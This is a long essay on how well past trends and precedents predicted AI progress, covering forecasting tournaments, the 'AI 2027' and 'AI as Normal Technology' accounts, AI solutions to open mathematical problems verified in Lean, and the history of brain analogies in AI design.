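Yudkowsky mostly avoided dates in 2008, so it is hard to judge how well he predicted the pace of AI. His earlier forecasts were worse. In the late 1990s he thought that nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, would probably destroy humanity within about a decade. Critics see a habit of dramatic and overconfident predictions. His defenders answer that he was very young, and that people who never make bold predictions have no record to attack. Both points are fair, and almost any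 prolific writer would look foolish if judged only by the worst predictions from 30 years of work.

Yudkowsky did better when he gave a number. In early 2022 he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best high school students. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Giving twice as high a probability as a rival to one event that happened is only mild evidence of better judgment. But 16% was also about seven times the figure that a group of proven forecasters gave later in 2022.

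### A tournament in 2022

Those forecasters took part in a tournament about threats to humanity run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions about the near future. The others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on AI.

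| What AI did better than expected | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from high school competitions) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give the whole set a chance of about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 according to the specialists, which is about 65 times as high.

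But better language models contributed to all four results. If AI could reach the gold standard only by also doing this well on the other three tests, the chance of all four results would equal the chance of reaching the gold standard. The specialists put that chance at 8.6% and the other group put it at 2.3%, so the results would favor the specialists by less than 4 to 1.

The specialists were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the specialists were further off. So specialists may have done better on AI partly because people tend to expect a lot from their own field, and high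 expectations turned out to be more accurate for AI.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat continuing the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so their success does not show that anyone could have predicted AI by extrapolating from its past results.

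### Which trend should a forecaster continue?

Even extending a trend requires deciding where it starts. In January 2026 the best AI model had a time horizon of about five hours, meaning that it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer that long. The time horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed 24 hours, in case progress had recently sped up.

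Within two months, a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast was much too low. The new estimate was very rough, and the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. But Epoch AI, a research group, found that several other measures had also clearly accelerated at about the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in 2024.

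This resembles Yudkowsky's warning about extending a pattern after its causes have changed, since most of the points on the long trend came from models that answered almost immediately. Epoch AI adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, knew about the faster trend but was unsure whether it would last. In Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he says he often forecast halfway between the two trends, which is like setting q, the probability of a new generator, at one half. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94%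 by September 2026.

Todd also misread the early scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and on the scale where progress had been steady, it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. But it seems natural to see a gain of two points and expect 6% next. Two people who trust the same record can therefore make very different forecasts from it.

AI researchers underestimated progress in mathematics even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one with a million-dollar Millennium Prize, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

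Some well-known forecasts were too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions whose dates had passed by August 2026, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site seeks out attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that people could have forecast well by assuming that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

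### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

Two detailed accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the world in much the same way as electricity or the internet. They did not mean that the changes would be small. They meant that several slow steps separate an invention from its effect on the economy:

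1. Researchers develop a new method or a better model.
2. Companies turn it into products that are reliable enough to use.
3. People and firms start using the products.
4. Firms reorganize their work around them, and laws and habits adjust.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for AI is electric power. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improved quickly.

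*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a much faster future. In its scenario, AI companies use AI to speed up their own research, the improved AI speeds it up further, and machines far more capable than people exist by the end of 2027. The scenario also relies on precedent, since it extends trends and draws on earlier successful forecasts. But it adds a causal claim that the trends will steepen when AI does the research.

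*AI 2027*'s five writers called 2027 the most likely single year for the change, but thought it would more likely than not come later. Scott Alexander, one of the five, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario," faster than about four out of five of the ways things might go. The writers therefore expected events to move a little more slowly than the scenario.

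The scenario is easy to check because it contains many numbers.

| | Forecast in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly rate of revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when a leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's yearly rate of revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

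Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on such measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Although they were grading their own work, they chose a method that gave a lower figure than the 75% average they would have got by counting every prediction equally. By July 2026, with more data, they thought progress had been closer to 75% as fast.

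Other forecasters made similar errors on the same measures. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the typical forecast for the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the actual score was 81%. The same forecasters expected the leading companies to earn about half as much as those companies did. They had underestimated how much customers would pay for AI that was less capable than forecast.

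*AI as Normal Technology* contains far fewer numbers, so it is harder to prove wrong. The evidence on adoption, at least, fits its account. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that use of AI is growing rapidly, but most American firms still use it lightly or not at all. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026.

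### AI research speeds up

The scenario depends most on the claim that AI will speed up AI research, and in late 2026 there was better evidence for it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

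The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current speed-up. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of it. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a log scale, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

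The estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test results are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and readers cannot check the most important parts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative because it might help other developers move faster. Anthropic evidently takes seriously the leaks that Hanson expected to keep competitors close together.

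Few people had expected AI R&D to accelerate so much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

This may be the kind of case Yudkowsky had trouble finding in 2008, in which rough reasoning about causes predicted better than extrapolating a surface trend. Many people who relied on past rates of progress did not allow for machines speeding up the research. But a doubling is far less than he had imagined. Human researchers are still involved, and the next improvements may be harder to find.

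Reasoning about causes has not given anyone a steady date, either. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the sudden take-off of AI moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. At the end of 2025, his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. After METR's report, he and his coauthors all thought that AI able to replace a company's researchers would probably arrive in 2027. These milestones differ slightly, and forecasters should change their minds when they learn something. But the dates moved largely because of new measurements, so anyone using them still relies heavily on trends.

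### A small effect on the economy so far

The economy has changed much less than the models. Carollo and colleagues found that AI has so far had only small effects on jobs and productivity growth. Productivity has picked up recently, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of today's AI.

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve model to estimate how building data centers had affected the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But about one percentage point of this went to imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The construction boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in stock prices.

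These figures do not include any gains from using AI. Furman, an economist who once advised President Obama, thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large."

Investment in AI is a poor match for most precedents. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that spending will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share than Americans devoted to canals, railroads, electric power, highways or telecommunications networks in their boom years. Investors are paying for an effect that has not yet appeared, as they did with some railroads.

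### Did precedent fail on capability and hold on the economy?

Precedent had some success in predicting AI capability. Although Hanson's poll of researchers and the superforecasters' low probabilities were far off, and the long trend in time horizons was too slow, extrapolating the trend since 2024 would have worked well for a while. It would still have missed some of the speed-up at Anthropic, because AI had contributed much less to research when that trend began.

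Precedent has so far held for AI's effect on the economy, plausibly because most of the causes that made electricity slow to spread are still present. AI has changed how researchers develop AI, but a hospital or an insurance company still has much the same managers, contracts and legal duties as before.

The causes that slowed the adoption of electricity may not slow the adoption of AI. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electric motors, but an AI system that can do an employee's whole job might need no such redesign, and it could even plan any reorganization that was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a firm must still find out whether it can trust the system, which takes time however capable the system is. The two sides disagree about whether AI can do the slow part of adopting a technology.

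The small economic effect is also weak evidence against the faster account, because both accounts allowed for it. The writers of AI 2027 imagined a booming stock market and trouble for young programmers by late 2026, but put most of the upheaval later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slow account gave a 95% chance of little effect on the economy by now and the fast account gave 80%. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the slow one a probability of

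0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

Todd had also expected most of the economy to carry on as usual for a while, even though he thought very advanced AI might arrive by 2030. And the first 20 months can provide only weak support for a forecast that covers decades.

### How much can a few forecasts prove?

There are now hundreds of scored forecasts about AI, but they are not hundreds of separate tests. If n results all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as the average of

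n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Collecting more hardly helps, because with that correlation even a million are worth no more than two. Forecasts about math tests, software tests and company revenue all depend on whether AI keeps improving, so one surprise can make the same people look wise on every question.

Accuracy on near-term questions may also be a poor guide to accuracy on distant ones. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no connection with how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 participants discussed that risk in detail. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, such as human extinction, at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. These estimates differ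 by a factor of more than 160, and we cannot determine which is closer to the truth from 2025 test scores.

The next tournament questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and specialists at 9%. Others concern how many people in rich countries are in the labor force and how much of America's GDP comes from software and information services. Those answers will be more useful for judging the economic forecasts than anything available in 2026.

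## What do AI solutions to open mathematical problems show?

AI has exceeded forecasts most clearly in mathematics, which is also a good place to test how useful old answers are for new problems. Language models learn largely from what people have already written. When a model solves a problem that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, they can search the solution for ideas they recognize.

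### Hundreds of solutions at once

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 its model had attempted. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By early December, people and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

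Counterexamples are a minority of the AI results. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a general claim, and a computer can sometimes find one by searching through huge numbers of cases, which requires no understanding of why the claim fails. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 78 of 372.

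We learn little about the other 91% of problems from the model's failures on them. The published results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, while mathematicians often spend years on one question.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million. There are 78,498, so the formula is off by 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error in counting primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is one million.

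On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge calls it a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a related problem. Stepanov was counting the solutions of equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1 in "clock arithmetic," where the numbers start again from 0 when they reach a prime p. With p = 5, this equation has 8 solutions. In general, its number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p, and this square-root limit is the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. André Weil had proved such limits in the 1940s with more advanced methods. Stepanov's argument was simpler:

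1. Construct a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so many times over, as (x − 1)³ is zero three times over at x = 1.
2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting the repeats.
3. If each of N solutions is a zero m times over, then N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m.

If a polynomial of degree 600 is zero 50 times over at each solution, there can therefore be at most 12 solutions. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity, and the argument depends on making it large.

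Mathematicians had known for decades that the clock version resembled Riemann's original problem. They also knew why Stepanov's proof did not carry over. It detects repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Hesse had warned about this kind of known, essential difference.

Alpöge had been combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simpler "toy" setting, and steered Claude toward a similar situation involving the primes. There, a long chain of theta lifts took the place of multiplicity. Theta lifts are an established way to turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude suggested a chain of about √X steps for primes up to X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

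Alpöge contributed the old proof to imitate, the toy setting and the general direction. Claude did much of the technical work, in an area of number theory that Alpöge says he has not mastered, and he wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me." The difference that had blocked the analogy was real, but they got past it by finding something else that could serve the same purpose, as the adaptive baker looks for a substitute for eggs.

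Alpöge wrote this account within a week of finishing, with the help of a timeline that Claude compiled, and it may not divide the credit exactly right. Other mathematicians are still working out how the proof goes. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, that lists the published results the proof uses. The guide still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove itself. The proof has already shrunk from about 17 million lines of computer code in the first version to 76,000 in a version five days later.

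### Old tricks in distant places

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a trick of his own in OpenAI's release. The trick replaces a manifold (a shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun about the curvature of manifolds, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. OpenAI's model drew on both papers to solve two problems that Sauer said "could not be farther apart." He called the solutions "deeply creative."

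In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, most people failed to apply an idea across such different subjects until someone gave them a hint. The model may have done it without one, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its results, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone gave the model hints for the rest.

The human contribution was smaller in a result from November 23. The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, such as a group of towns that need cables. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. They described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI," and their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

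Researchers had come very close to this before. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan reached the same speed with an algorithm that makes random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found one without random choices that was only very slightly slower. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that it was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they did not know how fast that was. If the new algorithm works only by comparing costs, as theirs does, then theirs was already as fast.

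People disagree about how to describe the models' work. Claude found an earlier result about the zeta function after someone asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic presented the result as a case of AI extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits OpenAI's papers with "clever new ideas" that people have yet to understand. He adds in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expects some of the ideas to have uses once people understand them.

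Both descriptions can be true, since a new way of combining old tools is itself a new idea. Mathematicians mostly work this way too, and Sauer began his comment with the old saying that every mathematician has only a few tricks. But nobody has yet checked how many of the 372 results rely on a trick that someone can trace, and people are more likely to report cases where they recognize their own work.

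### Unsolved, but not unprecedented

None of these unsolved problems was unprecedented, because the underlying mathematics had not changed. The truth of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, depended on the same axioms and rules of logic as every earlier theorem, so no new cause could make the old tools stop working.

Some of the problems were unsolved mainly because few people had tried them with modern tools. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, hoped that techniques Erdős had never known would solve many of the obscure ones and leave a core of hard ones. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier but were still listed as open. Bloom also had to work out what Erdős meant when a problem was ambiguous.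 A model that solves a well-stated problem benefits from the work of whoever stated it, which is easy to overlook when counting what AI has solved.

By this standard, probably no mathematical problem would ever be unprecedented, which limits what we can learn from these results. They show that old tools can solve much more than their makers had managed to solve with them, but not how useful old cases are once the causes have changed.

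Forecasts of when the problems would be solved, however, depended on who was trying to solve them. AI was a new kind of problem solver, with different strengths from the people whose progress made up the record, so researchers who knew a problem well could still predict that its solution would come decades later than it did.

### When failure looked like proof

Computer scientists who study how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size have based a theory on failed searches for faster methods. It is very hard to prove that no faster method exists, so when many clever people had looked for one without success, researchers often assumed there was none and worked out what would follow. In October 2026, AI systems helped to refute three of these assumptions.

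The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. In one version, a dinner party has n possible guests and conditions that each name three of them, such as "Anna comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away." The puzzle is to decide whether any guest list meets every condition. There are 2ⁿ possible guest lists, or about a quadrillion for 50 guests.

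Better methods had cut the number of steps to roughly 1.62ⁿ by 1985, 1.33ⁿ by 1999 and 1.307ⁿ by 2011. With the 2011 method, 50 guests take about 650,000 steps, and every ten extra guests multiply the work by more than 14. After 2011 the record hardly improved. According to the hypothesis, the base can't be lowered past some number greater than 1, so the worst-case time always grows exponentially. Cook (2026) announced in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that no such limit exists.

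OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it separately. OpenAI published its refutation on October 26, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. Here 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. With enough guests, such an algorithm takes fewer steps than 1.307ⁿ, 1.01ⁿ or any other fixed number above 1 raised to the power n. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, with no human input. Two systems trained on much the same literature reached similar results within weeks, which suggests that the necessary tools were already available. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts."

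The other two problems are 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. The task in 3SUM is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, as −5, 1 and 4 do. In all-pairs shortest paths, it is to find the shortest route between every two of n towns on a map. The standard methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for all-pairs shortest paths, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, however small. On October 5, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams posted a paper showing that this was possible. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it.

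| Problem | Growth that researchers took to be the limit | Growth with the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 2^(cn), for some fixed c above 0 | 2^o(n) |
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 |

Researchers had based many results on these assumptions. For example, they had shown that a fast way to check whether three of n points lie on a line would also give a fast way to solve 3SUM. Because they believed 3SUM was slow, they concluded that the points problem was slow too. The link is still valid, but it no longer gives a reason to think that the points problem needs n² steps. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not show that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Growth can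 be slower than exponential and still be enormous, as with 2^√n, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for 10,000 guests.

### What the failures had shown

For practical purposes, the old precedents were nearly right. The saving for 3SUM is a factor of n^0.0008, which is about 1% for a million numbers. To halve the work, one would need a list of

2^(1/0.0008) = 2^1250 ≈ 10^376

numbers, and that ignores any extra cost of running the more complicated method. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT simply tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. (The clauses are the conditions on the guest list.) There are only about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. A programmer who had learned from experience not to expect a fast method for every large 3-SAT puzzle was right in October 2026 and still is.

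The mistake was to treat a record of failed attempts as though it applied to every possible method and to puzzles of any size. How much such a record shows depends on how likely people were to succeed if success was possible. Let h be the initial probability that no faster method exists, and f the chance that researchers would find one in any given decade if it did exist. After k decades without success, the probability that there is no such method is

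h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − f)^k)

Suppose h is 50% and researchers have failed for three decades. If they had a 60% chance of success in each decade, the probability rises to 94%. If they had only a 10% chance, it rises to 58%, so the thirty years of failure provide very little evidence. Both figures are too high if later researchers mostly repeated methods that had already failed.

Nobody could measure f, but one reason to think it was small is that a programmer wouldn't stumble upon a method that helps only with lists too long to write down. Researchers had also failed for decades to prove the hypotheses, but few took this as evidence against them, because proofs of that kind are so difficult. Difficulty could also explain the failure to find faster methods.

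Some experts had been cautious. Ryan Williams, who studies the limits of computation, had long doubted a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis; both versions were later refuted. In 2014 he had also found a method for all-pairs shortest paths that was faster than n³, though by less than any fixed power of n. These were signs that the assumed limits on running time might not hold, but they gave no way to tell how much faster algorithms could get.

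### What a computer can check

Maier notes that people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Going by that record alone, anyone should have given Alpöge's announcement very little chance of being right. Within a day, mathematicians had good reason to ignore the record, because he had released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

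Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they did before certifying this one:

1. They confirmed that the Lean version of the hypothesis was the right statement. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
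2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools compared the theorem that Alpöge's code proves with the statement in Mathlib, and found that they were the same.
4. Several independent programs checked the proof itself, in case one of them had a flaw.

The first step matters because Lean can check that a proof is valid but not that it proves what people think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and someone who forgets this can write a version that looks right but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. When a statement depends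 on thousands of lines of new definitions, as in a recent proof about the classification of finite simple groups, which describe symmetries, people may not have read them all.

When checking takes so little effort, even analogies that an expert would reject are worth testing. A model can propose thousands of bad ideas and waste little more than computing time. It can try an old trick on a new problem without an explanation of why the trick should work, because the check will show whether it does.

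A proof also settles cases that nobody has examined. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the standard formula for the number of primes below a given number sometimes predicts too few. In every case anyone has counted, it predicts too many, so someone relying on precedent would wrongly conclude that it always does. The first place where it is known to predict too few is near 10^316.

### Problems without such a check

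Success on problems whose answers can be checked is much weaker evidence about problems whose answers can't be checked. Suppose that OpenAI's model had given a confident answer to all 4,000 problems and that only the 372 published results were right. Someone with a perfect way of checking could have picked out all 372, but anyone without one would have been left with 4,000 answers, 91% of them wrong.

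The real results were better than that. Only 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof, yet by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. The three withdrawn papers shared a sign error and had no Lean code. This is an encouraging record for unchecked mathematics, although few people had time to read the papers before then. Mathematicians also share a standard for what counts as a proof, even when they don't use a computer to check it.

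People trying to reduce crime in a city have no such standard. They may not agree on what the problem is, as Rittel and Webber observed, or on whether a policy has solved it. Other problems have a clear answer that comes too late. A surgeon, for example, may have to wait twenty years to learn how well an implant holds up. A model could suggest a thousand policies or implants as easily as a thousand proofs, but people could try only a few, and some mistakes would hurt people.

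Formal logic shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, so it cannot fill this gap. A computer could have checked every step of an argument that TGN1412, the drug that was safe in monkeys, would be safe in people. The argument would still have failed if it relied on the false premise that human and monkey immune cells respond in the same way.

Models may also be less capable on such problems. Developers train them partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, so the models get more practice on problems with checkable answers. The mathematical results don't show that AI will do badly elsewhere, and a model that finds distant similarities between two branches of geometry might also find them between two diseases. But a doctor would still have to decide whether the similarity is worth a trial, and a record of correct proofs is a poor guide to how often the model is right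 about patients.

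## Which lessons carry over to open problems in AI design?

AI designers can rarely check an idea as conclusively as a mathematician can check a proof. They decide what to build next based on what worked before, comparisons with brains and other machines, and theories that may be incomplete. The comparison with the brain is the oldest of these guides, and Yudkowsky once thought it was worthless.

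### "Science by voodoo doll"

A neural network learns by changing the strengths of the connections between its units. In a 2008 essay on surface analogies and deep causes, Yudkowsky ridiculed people who built such a network and expected it to think because the brain is also a network. He called this "science by voodoo doll." He wrote that the units resembled brain cells about as closely as a ball bearing resembles a foot, and that earthworms have neurons too. Copying one visible feature of the brain gave no reason to expect its other features to follow.

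A computer chip, by contrast, adds because its designers understand addition well enough to prove that the circuit will do it, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. If the chip computes 2 + 2 as 5, they can trace the fault, whereas someone whose network fails to think doesn't know where to look. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without referring to the brain, how the program would produce intelligence.

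Fifty years of disappointment were on his side. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. But the simplest kind of perceptron can't even tell when exactly one of two switches is on. Suppose its single unit fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where each x is 1 if that switch is on and 0 if it is off. The unit must stay silent when both are off, so t can't be negative. It must fire when either switch is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than t as well, and the unit wrongly fires when both are on.

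A single-layer perceptron cannot detect when exactly one of two switches is on, but an extra layer of units solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one switch is on, another detects that both are on, and the output unit fires when the first is active and the second is not. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analyzed such limits of perceptrons in 1969. Asking how closely a perceptron resembled a brain could not have revealed this fault or its solution.

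In 2012 a neural network won the main contest for recognizing objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for its best rival. Neural networks now write software and prove theorems, and their developers still can't explain in any detail how they do it. So Yudkowsky was wrong that designers would need such an explanation.

Whether the brain analogy was right or merely lucky depends on what people concluded from it. Brains show that many simple units can acquire general abilities by changing the strengths of their connections, so the approach was never hopeless. That is a much weaker claim than "my network will think," a prediction people had been getting wrong since 1958. They could not learn from the analogy how much data or computing power they would need, or how to train the network. The usual training method works backward from each error to adjust every connection,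 and neuroscientists have not established that the brain does anything similar.

Researchers also tried to get intelligence by imitating evolution, ant colonies and formal logic. With so many attempts, one spectacular success is not strong evidence that imitation is a good method. But those who persisted with neural networks had better reasons than the resemblance to brains, since banks were already using neural networks to read handwritten checks in the 1990s.

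The resemblance between AI and the brain is still in dispute. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) emphasizes that brain cells are much more varied than artificial units, and Sussillo (2026), in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, describes how far neuroscience and AI have moved apart. But Space Daily's *In January 2026, scientists reported that the human brain processes spoken language* (2026) describes a study in which the brain's steps from sound to meaning lined up with the successive layers of a language model. This structural similarity may not be deep, because almost any system has to identify words before it can work out what they mean.

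### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, drew a different rule from the same history. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on what experts know. He thought AI research kept going through the same stages:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
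2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.
4. Someone else makes the breakthrough with search or learning on a much larger scale.

In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced their hand-designed detectors for edges and simple shapes with networks that learn which features to detect.

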